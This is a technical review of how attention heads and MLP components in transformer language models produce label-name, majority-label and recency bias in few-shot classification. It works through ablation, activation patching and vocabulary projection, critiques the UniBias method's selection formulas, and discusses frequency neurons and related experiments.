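# Attention heads and MLP components that produce label and recency bias in few-shot prediction

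## Label and recency bias, and the model parts that can produce them

Few-shot prediction uses a language model as a classifier without updating its weights. The user writes a prompt with a few solved examples (the demonstrations) and one unsolved input (the query), then takes the model's next word as the answer. Anything the model learns about the task must therefore come from the prompt. But features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task, such as the order of its lines, also affect the answer.

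*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports an example with only two demonstrations. The prompt contains a film review that calls a sequel fairly lame, labelled Negative, followed by one that recommends a quiet independent film, labelled Positive. With this prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. When the two demonstrations were swapped, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about chance. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the swap must have changed the model's answer on at least 37% of the reviews.

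### Recency, majority-label and label-name bias

Zhao and colleagues trace this instability to three preferences, including recency bias and majority-label bias. Recency bias is a preference for the labels of the last demonstrations, regardless of the query. Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that occurs most often in the prompt. The two biases can favor different labels. After three Positive demonstrations and one final Negative, GPT-3 answered Negative on nearly 90% of a test set in which both classes were equally common, so recency bias was stronger in this case. A single demonstration can't distinguish the two biases, because the only label in the prompt is both the last and the most frequent.

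Label-name bias is a model's preference for a label word even without any demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues call it common token bias. On DBPedia, a dataset of texts divided equally among 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sort label biases by origin. Vanilla-label bias, also called label-name bias, comes from the label words themselves. Context-label bias comes from the prompt and includes recency bias, majority-label bias and any effect of the template. They add domain-label bias, which comes from the kind of text the task deals with. In their example, a model must classify patients as "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Medical text is mostly about people who are ill, so its everyday vocabulary biases the model towards "sick" even when the patient is healthy.

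To measure this, Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, strings of random words in place of a query. Random English words produced no preference between "neutral" and "hate". Random words from a hate-speech dataset produced a probability of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", although the strings had no meaning. Their score for the bias is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of label probabilities,

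$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random words from the task})\right|,$$

which comes to 0.45 here if "no preference" means an even split. Domain-label bias is awkward for any definition of bias as something independent of the query. It does not depend on which query the user asks, but it does depend on the queries all coming from one corpus.

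### Two senses of "frequent"

In this literature, a "frequent label" may be a word that is common in the model's training text or a label that many demonstrations in the prompt carry. Using equal numbers of each label in the prompt removes only the second kind of frequency. In its summary of earlier work, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the bias from the prompt "majority bias" and the bias from the training text "common token bias".

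Label-name bias is distinct from the training frequency of label names. Zhao and colleagues found a moderate correlation (r = 0.67) between how common a DBPedia label name is on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it without demonstrations. Fei and colleagues call frequency one possible cause of the bias. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats "vanilla label bias" and "common token bias" as two names for one thing, which loses the distinction between the bias and its possible cause.

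Later measurements suggest it should be kept. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label words in five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B generate text from left to right, as GPT-3 does, and the other three fill in masked words over several passes. In 45 combinations of model and word pair, the model almost always gave the same label, whatever the query. The model's preference without any demonstrations predicted that label in 33 of the 45. Word frequency did so in 7 of the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, which is no better than guessing. Frequency is a poor definition of the bias, though it may well be one of several causes, and 14 cases are few.

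Their results also show that the order of demonstrations affects predictions when neither label has a majority. With four demonstrations for each label, Llama-3 answered "ancient" on 98% of queries when the labels "ancient" and "modern" alternated. When the same demonstrations were grouped by label, its answers shifted to "modern".

### What heads and MLP layers add

The architecture of a transformer lets us ask which parts of the network produce a preference of this kind. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. To predict the next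 token, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

Attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ when it enters the head, the head adds to position $q$ the vector

$$h_q = \sum_{j} A_{qj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The weights $A_{qj}$ come from query-key scores, which compare position $q$ with itself and each earlier position, and they sum to one. They determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value-output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable and that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own output. They studied small models without MLP layers, but the formula for a single head also holds in models that have them.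 One well-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

Either half of an attention head can produce a bias. The query-key half, which determines where the head attends, can produce recency bias. Suppose a head at the answer position always gives 0.6 of its attention to the last label and 0.2 to the first, and pushes the prediction towards any label it copies by one unit for each unit of attention. With two different labels in the prompt, its net push is 0.4 units towards the last one on every query, and swapping the demonstrations reverses the push. The value-output half, which determines what the head writes, can produce label bias. Another head might attend to both labels equally but write "positive" more strongly than "negative". If the prompt has as many positive as negative demonstrations, that head favours "positive"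 whatever their order.

The MLP layer that follows the heads works on one position at a time. Its output, in the form that Zhou and colleagues use, is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Training fixes $k_i$ and $v_i$, so only the coefficients $m_i$ change with the input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) reports that the vectors $v_i$ often correspond to concepts a person can recognise, and that they raise the probability of words belonging to those concepts. An MLP vector that raises the probability of "positive" more than "negative", and whose coefficient hardly varies, is an obvious candidate for a source of label-name bias. An MLP vector can also amplify a recency bias that began in an attention head,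 because the MLP's input at the answer position includes what the heads have added there.

### The margin as a sum

For a task with two labels, the quantity to explain is the margin, which is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a margin of 2 nats means that the model assigns one label about seven times the probability of the other. Both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels, so the margin equals the difference between the two labels' logits.

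Since the final vector is a sum, the margin is one too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write it, with slightly different letters, as

$$M = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot f_l\Big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ are the outputs of the heads and $f_l$ those of the MLP layers, all at the answer position. The vector $w$ is the difference between the output directions of the two labels, with the gain of the final normalisation folded in, and $\rho$ is the root-mean-square size of the final vector. Gao and Gao recomputed the right-hand side from recorded outputs and compared it with the model's own margin. The average discrepancy was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. In Qwen3-4B, on prompts with twelve demonstrations, the average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention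 in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11.

The divisor $\rho$ in this sum depends on all the components, so removing one rescales the rest. Because $\rho$ is positive, this rescaling can change the size of the margin but not its sign. More importantly, the sum counts only what each component writes directly into the final vector. A head in layer 20 may write almost nothing in the direction $w$ and still determine the answer, because heads in layer 30 use its output.

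Gao and Gao subtract the wrong label's log-probability from the right label's. This difference suits the study of competence, but bias tends to cancel out when the difference is averaged over a balanced test set, because a constant push towards "positive" raises it on positive queries and lowers it by the same amount on negative ones. Measuring the bias requires subtracting in a fixed order, such as "positive" minus "negative", as the rest of this section does.

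### Bias as the part that does not vary with the query

In this invented example, one component adds 0.8 nats in favour of "positive" on every query, and the second column below shows the total contribution from the rest of the model.

| Query | Other evidence (nats) | Margin with the component | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.9 | +2.7 | positive |
| B | +0.4 | +1.2 | positive |
| C | −0.3 | +0.5 | positive (negative without it) |
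| D | −0.7 | +0.1 | positive (negative without it) |
| E | −1.5 | −0.7 | negative |

The component flips the answers to exactly those queries whose other evidence favours "negative" by less than 0.8 nats. It does nothing to E, and it makes the answers to A and B more confident without changing them. The damage therefore depends on both the component's size and the number of queries whose other evidence lies between −0.8 and 0 nats.

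Real components are seldom so uniform. Take one that contributes +1.8 nats when the query is praise and −0.2 when it is a complaint. Over a balanced set of queries it averages +0.8, and around that average it moves up or down by 1.0 in the correct direction. So a contribution $c(q)$ splits into

$$c(q) = b + d(q),$$

where $b$ is the average over queries with the demonstrations fixed, and $d(q)$ is what remains. The bias of the component is $b$, the part that does not vary with the query, and $d(q)$ is its response to the query. The set of queries has to be balanced, since otherwise $b$ absorbs some genuine evidence. It also has to come from a stated corpus, because domain-label bias is part of $b$ within one corpus and may be absent from the next.

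Testing the demonstrations in a second order lets us split $b$ further. If the component's average is +1.1 when a positive demonstration comes last and +0.5 when a negative one does, half the sum (0.8) is a preference for "positive" present in both orders, and half the difference (0.3) is a shift toward the last demonstration's label. If the prompt has as many positive as negative demonstrations, the 0.8 includes label-name bias and the 0.3 is recency bias.

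This definition is broader than the one in *UniBias*. Zhou and colleagues count an MLP vector as biased only if, among other conditions, its coefficient is nearly the same for all samples, as measured by the standard deviation divided by the mean. The component that always adds 0.8 nats would meet this condition. The one that adds +1.8 or −0.2 would not, although its constant part is just as large. Switching it off would remove useful evidence along with the bias.

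For at least one sentiment prompt, a model's label bias can fairly be described as a constant added to the margin between the labels. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 became 94% accurate on this prompt if it answered "positive" only above a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.50, which corresponds to a constant of about 0.75 nats. Guo and Yuan studied 45 conditions in which a model gave almost the same label to every query. In each condition, they subtracted the average margin over the test queries, a form of calibration. This restored the balance between labels in all 45 conditions, so a constant offset accounts for the lopsided answers in every case. Accuracy recovered in 36 conditions, and in the other nine the centred margins carried no information about the query.

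The narrow band in the table also helps in interpreting a puzzling result about majority-label bias. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable ("Yes") or not ("No"). With three "Yes" demonstrations and one "No", it accepted 86.0% of 200 fixed answers from one benchmark, where human judges accepted 56.5%. With three "No" and one "Yes", it accepted 58.0%, so the opposite skew had no comparable effect. A second benchmark gave the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues interpret the bias as a term added to the "Yes" logit and suggest that a "No" skew must first cancel the judge's existing lean towards "Yes". This explanation seems incomplete, because any such lean is already present with balanced prompts, which gave acceptance rates of about 55%. An equally large push towards "No" should have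 flipped some accepted answers, unless few of them lay close to the boundary. Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether the push was smaller or few answers lay in the band. The experiment also used only one "Yes"-heavy set of demonstrations, whose mix of question types differed from the other sets, though prompts with a single demonstration showed an effect in the same direction.

### Vocabulary projection, ablation and patching

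Researchers often use three techniques to search for biased components. Each measures something different, and much of the disagreement over label bias comes from treating their results as interchangeable.

Vocabulary projection multiplies a component's output by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. These scores show which words the output would favour if it went straight to the prediction. When restricted to the two labels and computed with the final normalisation, the projection is the component's term in the sum for $M$. It involves no intervention, so it doesn't show what later layers do with the output. A related method, the logit lens, projects the whole residual stream at a middle layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such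 as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and records the change in the margin, including any change that passes through later layers. The choice of replacement decides what the experiment measures:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the output. It shows what happens when the component contributes nothing at all, constant part included. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, zeros are typically unlike anything the later layers met in training, so a change in the answers may partly reflect that shock.
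- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of prompts, and shows how much the model relies on the component's variation across that set.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on another prompt, and averages the effect over many such draws. If a query has other evidence of −0.3 and the component contributes +1 or −1 with equal odds, mean ablation gives "negative" every time, whereas resampling gives "positive" in half the draws.

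*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what is constant. This is usually an advantage, but when studying bias, the constant part is the bias itself. For example, if the component that adds +1.8 or −0.2 is replaced by its average over queries under one fixed set of demonstrations, it always adds 0.8. This removes the useful evidence and leaves the bias intact. Averaging over prompts that end equally often in either label also removes the recency part, but label-name bias survives. A report that "ablating head X reduced the bias" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement values and the prompts they came from. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies an image model, also criticizes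 papers for leaving replacement values and reference distributions implicit.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting an activation during one run with the activation saved from a run on a different input. It lists resample ablation as another name for the method, and the two work the same way mechanically but differ in how the second prompt is chosen. Gao and Gao use twins, which are prompts that match token for token except in one span, and measure how much of the difference between the two answers a given activation accounts for. Suppose a prompt has a margin of +0.9 nats and its reordered twin has a margin of −0.3. If patching one head's output from the twin into the first run lowers the margin to +0.6, that head accounts for 0.3 of the 1.2 nats between them. The comparison cancels any effect that is the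 same in both prompts, so patching between two orders of the same demonstrations can locate recency bias but will miss a label-name bias that is equally strong in both.

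## Evidence from reading what heads and MLP vectors write

Zhou and colleagues searched for the sources of label bias in Llama-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. Relying mainly on vocabulary projection, they attributed label-name bias to the MLP layers and recency bias to particular heads. Their method, UniBias, automatically searches for such components and switches them off.

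### Label preferences in the MLP vectors

MLP vectors are fixed after training, so anyone with the weights can project them onto the vocabulary without a prompt. For each label word, Zhou and colleagues found the MLP vectors in which the word was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, then added up its scores across those vectors. They compared these totals with how often Llama-2 predicted each word without demonstrations on queries from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews.

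"Positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model predicted it more often. The gap between "good" and "bad" was wider on both measures. But "disappointed" had a higher total than "satisfied", and the model predicted it more often.

Changing the label words while keeping the reviews is a useful control. If the model had favoured "positive" only because the reviews sounded favourable, it should have favoured "satisfied" too. But with only three word pairs, the totals would match the predictions in direction for all three one time in eight even if the two were unrelated.

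The totals also leave out the coefficients $m_i$, which determine how much of each vector an MLP layer writes. Suppose one vector gives "negative" a score of 3.0, another gives "positive" a score of 2.0, and neither affects the other word. If their coefficients on film reviews average 0.1 and 1.0, the total favours "negative" by 1.0, while the real output favours "positive" by 1.7. In Llama-2 the coefficients can also be negative, because each is the product of two functions of the input. A vector with a negative coefficient lowers the words at the top of its projection and raises those at the bottom. The top-ten rule therefore leaves out some vectors that may promote a label, because they rank it near the bottom.

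The output matrix could also explain the match. If it tends to give "positive" higher scores than "negative" for many kinds of vector, both the totals and the predictions will favour "positive", whatever the MLP layers have learned. Repeating the sum with random vectors of the same length would help separate the two explanations. The comparison omits attention heads, which can produce label-name bias too.

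### Heads 29 and 19 in layer 16

Recency bias depends on the order of the prompt, so finding its source requires running the model. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2 one positive and one negative demonstration from SST-2, followed by one of 40 queries, half of them positive. They then compared two heads in layer 16 (counting from zero) by how much attention each gave to the label words in the demonstrations, excluding the reviews themselves.

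Head 29 attended much more to the last demonstration, whether the query was positive or negative. It still did so when the two demonstrations were swapped, which rules out a simple preference for the word "positive" or "negative". The projection of the head's output onto the two labels was also lopsided, so the bias appears both in where the head attends and in what it writes.

Head 19 gave the two demonstrations nearly equal attention on average, but on 35 of the 40 queries (87.5%) it attended more to the one with the correct label. Choosing the label that received more of this head's attention would therefore be about as accurate as the whole model was on average on this dataset with one demonstration per class. In the split $b + d(q)$, head 29 has a large constant part and head 19 has a large response to the query.

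Head 19's score of 35 out of 40 is unlikely to be luck. Guessing would do that well less than once in a million tries. If all 1,024 of the model's heads guessed independently, the chance that any of them would score that high would still be less than one in a thousand. But the 40 queries appear to share one pair of demonstrations, and the head may match queries to other demonstrations less well. With only 40 queries, the 95% interval for its accuracy on this pair is also wide, from about 74% to 95%.

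Two demonstrations are also too few to show how head 29 weights labels by position. It might attend only to the last label, or its attention might fade gradually with distance. Both patterns favour the last label when there are two demonstrations, but they can push in opposite directions when there are more. Suppose a prompt has three negative demonstrations followed by a positive one. A head that attends only to the last label pushes towards "positive". A head with attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives "negative" 0.6 in total and "positive" 0.4, so it pushes towards "negative".

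A more serious gap is that the experiment only compares the heads with each other. It does not test whether Llama-2 answered with the last label more often when head 29 attended to it more strongly. Two heads are also too few to estimate how common each kind is. Zhou and colleagues chose head 29 because their selection method had flagged it, and it is one of eight heads that the method flagged frequently.

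Heads can also favour the start of a prompt. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, without demonstrations. One head consistently favoured the first option, whatever the correct answer, and continued to do so when the options changed order. The model also had a label-name bias towards "A". Since the first option is usually labelled "A", the two biases usually reinforce each other.

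### How UniBias selects components

Llama-2 7B has about 350,000 MLP vectors, far too many to inspect by hand. UniBias therefore applies three conditions to every vector, using $p$ unlabelled queries from the task. The vector must have something to do with the labels (relatedness), it must favour some labels over others (imbalance), and its contribution must be nearly the same on every query (low variance). For a task with $c$ labels, Zhou and colleagues write these as

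$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} g_j^{(k)} > t_1, \qquad \frac{1}{pc}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\left(g_j^{(k)}-\mu(g^{(k)})\right) > t_2, \qquad \frac{\sigma(m)}{\mu(m)} < t_3 .$$

Here $g_j^{(k)}$ is the projection's score for label $j$ on query $k$, and $\mu(g^{(k)})$ is the average score over the labels. The third condition uses the standard deviation of the vector's coefficient divided by the coefficient's mean. The scores cover only the first token of each label name, so if the tokenizer splits a name, other words may share the token that is scored.

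The imbalance condition cannot work as printed, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. For example, scores of 3.0 and 1.0 have a mean of 2.0 and deviations of +1.0 and −1.0. The left-hand side is therefore zero for every vector, so either all vectors meet the condition or none do, depending on whether $t_2$ is negative.

The version in the NeurIPS proceedings has the same formula. Zhou and colleagues explain there that they mean the deviation of each label's average score from the average over all labels, which suggests an absolute or squared deviation. Their appendices do not correct the formula, and their slides describe the condition only in words. The published text does not establish what they computed, but their released code should.

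For two labels, the mean absolute deviation is half the gap between the scores. The example below uses this measure, with invented vectors and thresholds of 2.0 for the sum, 0.5 for half the gap and 0.3 for the variation of the coefficient.

| MLP vector | "positive" | "negative" | Sum | Half the gap | Coefficient variation | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.14 | yes |
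| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | no |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 | no |
| D | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 | no |

Vector A has coefficients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 on four queries, so it favours "positive" by almost the same amount each time. Vector B has the same projection, but its coefficient alternates between 0.1 and 1.9, and UniBias keeps it because this variation may be a response to the query. Vector C raises both labels equally, so it cannot change which of them the model picks.

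With an average coefficient of 1.0, D moves the difference between the labels by 4.0, twice as much as A does. But D raises one label and lowers the other by the same amount, so its scores sum to zero and it fails the relatedness test. The sum measures how much a vector promotes the labels overall, while label bias depends on the difference between them. UniBias will therefore miss vectors like D unless the threshold $t_1$ is below zero.

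The low-variance condition can admit vectors whose coefficients vary widely. If a vector's average coefficient is negative, the ratio $\sigma(m)/\mu(m)$ is negative too, so it falls below any positive threshold however much the coefficient varies. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean would avoid this.

#### The conditions for attention heads

For a head, Zhou and colleagues project its output at the last position before the answer and apply the same measures of relatedness and imbalance. A head has no single coefficient like an MLP vector, so they compute the ratio of standard deviation to mean for each label's score and take a weighted sum. If each weight is the label's share of the total mean, as the formula seems to intend, the expression simplifies to

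$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sum_j \mu_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of label $j$'s score over the queries.

This ratio can be small even for a head that responds well to the query. For example, a head might give "positive" 11 and "negative" 9 on every positive query, and the reverse on every negative one, so that it always favours the correct label by 2. Over a balanced set of queries, both scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 2/20, or 0.1. The ratio is small because the head adds a large amount to both labels, even though the gap between them varies with the query.

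Whether UniBias keeps this useful head depends on how its unclear imbalance formula is read. If the method first averages each label's score over the queries, the labels tie at 10 and the head counts as balanced. If it first takes the absolute deviations within each query and then averages them, the imbalance is 1.0 and UniBias may switch the head off. The explanation in words suggests the first reading, but the printed formula starts with the deviations within each query. Computing the variance of the gap would avoid the problem.

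#### Choosing the thresholds

UniBias sets its thresholds by grid search on a labelled set with 20 samples per class. It keeps the combination that makes the model's average label logits most balanced when the selected components are turned off. Zhou and colleagues report that 80 combinations of thresholds for the MLP vectors led to only four different sets of vectors on SST-2, so the result is less sensitive to the exact thresholds than the number of combinations might suggest. In the paper's notation, however, the grid search minimises the same Bias function as the imbalance condition uses, which would make all the combinations tie if read literally.

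The grid search goes beyond reading projections because it accounts for what happens when the model runs without the selected components. But it evaluates each set as a whole, so removing a set can improve the balance even if the bias didn't begin there. Suppose the embedding and one head each push towards "positive" by 0.5 nats, and another head pushes towards "negative" by 0.2. Switching off the positive head lowers the net push by 0.5 nats, from 0.8 to 0.3. If there were also a head that contributed +0.8 on average, switching it off would lower the push by more, even if most of its contribution was useful evidence from an unbalanced sample.

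### Neurons tied to word frequency

Label-name bias may arise partly from how often each label word appears in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that shift predictions according to each token's frequency. A neuron here is one coefficient $m_i$ together with its MLP vector. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public, so they could count its tokens. When the model was less certain, its predictions tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies.

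To find the neurons responsible, they replaced the activation of one neuron in the final layer by its mean and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement after restoring the part of the logits that follows token frequency:

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l-l')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v .$$

The vector $l$ holds the original logits, $l'$ holds the logits after the replacement, and $v$ holds the log-frequency of every token, minus the average. If this correction removes much of the change in loss, the neuron was acting largely through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in Pythia 410M, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. Their evidence is stronger than a projection alone because they changed the neuron's activation and measured the result.

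One of these neurons also shows how a projection can mislead. The output of neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet Stolfo and colleagues found that higher activation moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, not further from them. They suggest this happens because the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them corrects the excess. The same could happen with labels. If the rest of the model favours "positive", a component that promotes "negative" may reduce bias, and switching it off would then make the bias worse.

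#### A frequency direction in the output matrix

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that frequency neurons belong to a more general mechanism. They found a single vector, $d$, which the output matrix turns into approximately the token frequencies of the training text. They could fit it from the matrix and a table of token counts, without running the model. Such a vector appears in all four model families they tested, in models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Any head or neuron that writes along $d$ raises or lowers the probability of common tokens.

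The final vector then splits into $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the prediction relies on token frequency. For two labels, this gives

$$M \approx \lambda \ln\frac{f_{\text{positive}}}{f_{\text{negative}}} + M_{\text{rest}},$$

where $f$ is a token's frequency and $M_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the remainder. If "positive" is 2.5 times as common as "negative", the frequency term adds about 0.92 nats at $\lambda = 1$ but only 0.09 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$. The approximation may be poor for a particular pair of words, since $d$ fits the vocabulary as a whole.

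On passages from Wikipedia, $\lambda$ fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and it rose again when they spliced in a different article. $\lambda$ therefore depends on how informative the context is, not just on its length. In Llama-3.1-70B it became negative, which favours rare tokens. If $\lambda$ is also low at the end of a few-shot prompt, word frequency should have little effect on the choice of label. This would fit Guo and Yuan's finding that frequency predicted the favoured label no better than guessing.

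Reducing the frequency term can change a model's answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on 1,536 school mathematics problems with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using eight worked examples in the prompt. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 at every generated token removed 14.3% of the errors, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Changes of the same size in a random direction only reduced accuracy. In one problem about sharing biscuits at a party, the model followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma and left out the host. With the smaller $\lambda$, it continued with "invited" and got the answer right. The best setting also reduced errors in each of nine models from three families, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two.

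In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tried a similar intervention, with less success, on tasks in which Llama 3 8B prefers common answers to correct ones, such as counting letters, forming acronyms and decoding simple ciphers. Removing the frequency direction that Stolfo and colleagues had described did not significantly improve performance. The prior in these tasks may concern more than single tokens. In one cipher, for example, the model decoded every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield".

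Label words raise the same difficulty. After "Sentiment:", a model's preference for "positive" may depend on how often the word follows similar phrases rather than how often it occurs in all text. A direction that encodes overall frequency cannot fully represent this. The preference could then be a real label-name bias that comes from the training text, even though word counts don't predict it.

Research suggests that models also process rare tokens in a widely distributed way. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that some neurons in the final MLP layer develop during training to matter disproportionately for predicting rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes such neurons as scattered through the model but coordinated in their activity, with no separate module for rare tokens. If label preferences are similarly distributed, a short list of neurons will not account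 for them.

The main experiments in this line of work use running text, repeated sequences, mathematics problems and letter puzzles, not label words in few-shot classification. The mathematics experiment comes closest because its prompts contain worked examples, but its answers are not a fixed set of labels. A direct test would be to measure $\lambda$ at the answer position, using several pairs of label words and presenting the demonstrations in both orders.

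### Effects that vocabulary projection misses

Fifteen layers follow layer 16 in Llama-2, and any of them can change the effect of head 29. Suppose the head directly adds 0.2 nats in favour of the last label. A later head may respond to its output and add another 0.5 nats, or late MLP layers may cancel most of the original 0.2. The projection gives 0.2 in both cases. It may also measure the direct effect poorly, because UniBias multiplies the head's output by the output matrix without the final normalisation.

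Because of normalisation, a projection can miss an effect even in the last layer, where no further heads or MLP layers intervene. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so in a projection they appear to have hardly any influence on the logits. But their output makes the final vector longer, and the normalisation then scales all the other contributions down. The model becomes less confident but usually keeps the same answer.

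Stolfo and colleagues checked this by replacing these neurons' activations with their means while holding the normalisation scale fixed. In GPT-2 Small, much of the neurons' effect on the loss disappeared. On repeated text, stopping neuron 2378 in layer 11 from rising above its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. This neuron responds to induction heads, and forcing three of them to attend to the first token brought its activation close to its level on text without repetition.

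Few-shot prompts also repeat their labels, so similar neurons might be active there. Rescaling the margin cannot create a preference between labels, but it could make a bias look smaller in nats. If these neurons halve every margin, a constant push of 0.8 nats becomes 0.4, but the evidence against it is also halved, so the model gives the same wrong answers.

The missing experiment for head 29 is to replace its output alone, with the demonstrations in both orders, and measure how much of Llama-2's preference for the last label passes through it. Zhou and colleagues instead tested their diagnosis by switching off groups of components together, which cannot isolate any one head's contribution.

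## Evidence from attention scores at the labels

A head's attention scores determine which labels it copies, so measuring them at the label positions tests for recency bias more directly than projecting the head's output does. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, measured these scores and also removed small groups of heads. They used "foo" and "bar" as labels because these words are unrelated to the task, so the model can learn which label goes with which class only from the demonstrations.

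### Twelve heads that support "foo" or "bar"

Yu and Ananiadou tested Llama-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and GPT-J, which has 448. They took sentences from five datasets covering financial news, news topics, Amazon reviews, hate speech and film reviews. Each prompt had four demonstrations and a query. The first two demonstrations came from one class and were labeled "bar", while the last two came from another class and were labeled "foo". The query belonged to the same class as the last two, so the correct answer was "foo". In a second version, they swapped the labels, so the correct answer was "bar".

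To find the important heads, Yu and Ananiadou set the parameters of one head at a time in the deeper layers to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. They also calculated how much each head's output directly raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, six heads scored highly on both measures for "foo" and another six for "bar". Yu and Ananiadou call the two groups fooheads and barheads.

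| Model | Correct label | Accuracy, intact | Without fooheads | Without barheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

According to the paper's summary, intervening on these heads reduces average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. The 24.4% is the average of the four cases in which the removed heads supported the correct label (0.01%, 35.4%, 10.6% and 51.4%), not the result of removing all twelve heads at once. In the other four cases, accuracy rose to about 99%.

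Removing six heads mainly made the model favour one label. Without its fooheads, Llama answered "bar" to almost everything, and its accuracy over both versions of the prompts was about 50%, which is chance. Without its barheads, its accuracy was 67%. The equivalent figures for GPT-J were 55% and 75%. The fall to 24.4% therefore reflects both a loss of ability to tell the classes apart and a new label bias that the removal created. Zero ablation makes such a bias more likely, because it also removes the constant part of the heads' output.

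### What the heads attend to and what they write

Yu and Ananiadou then split each head's output by position. Label positions accounted for 99.1% of the difference that the heads made between "foo" and "bar". The table shows the averages for prompts whose correct answer is "foo". The attention columns add up the attention to both positions of each label. The last two columns give the push towards "foo" per unit of attention, measured by vocabulary projection. Negative values favour "bar".

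| Heads | Attention to "foo" | Attention to "bar" | Push from reading "foo" | Push from reading "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama fooheads | 0.742 | 0.047 | +0.613 | −0.574 |
| Llama barheads | 0.369 | 0.195 | −0.075 | −0.658 |
| GPT-J fooheads | 0.540 | 0.037 | +0.958 | +0.099 |
| GPT-J barheads | 0.219 | 0.203 | −0.253 | −1.656 |

Llama's fooheads copy both labels about equally strongly, but they support "foo" because they attend to it sixteen times as much as to "bar". GPT-J's barheads push towards "bar" even when they attend to "foo". That part of their output does not depend on which demonstrations match the query, so it could contribute to a label-name bias.

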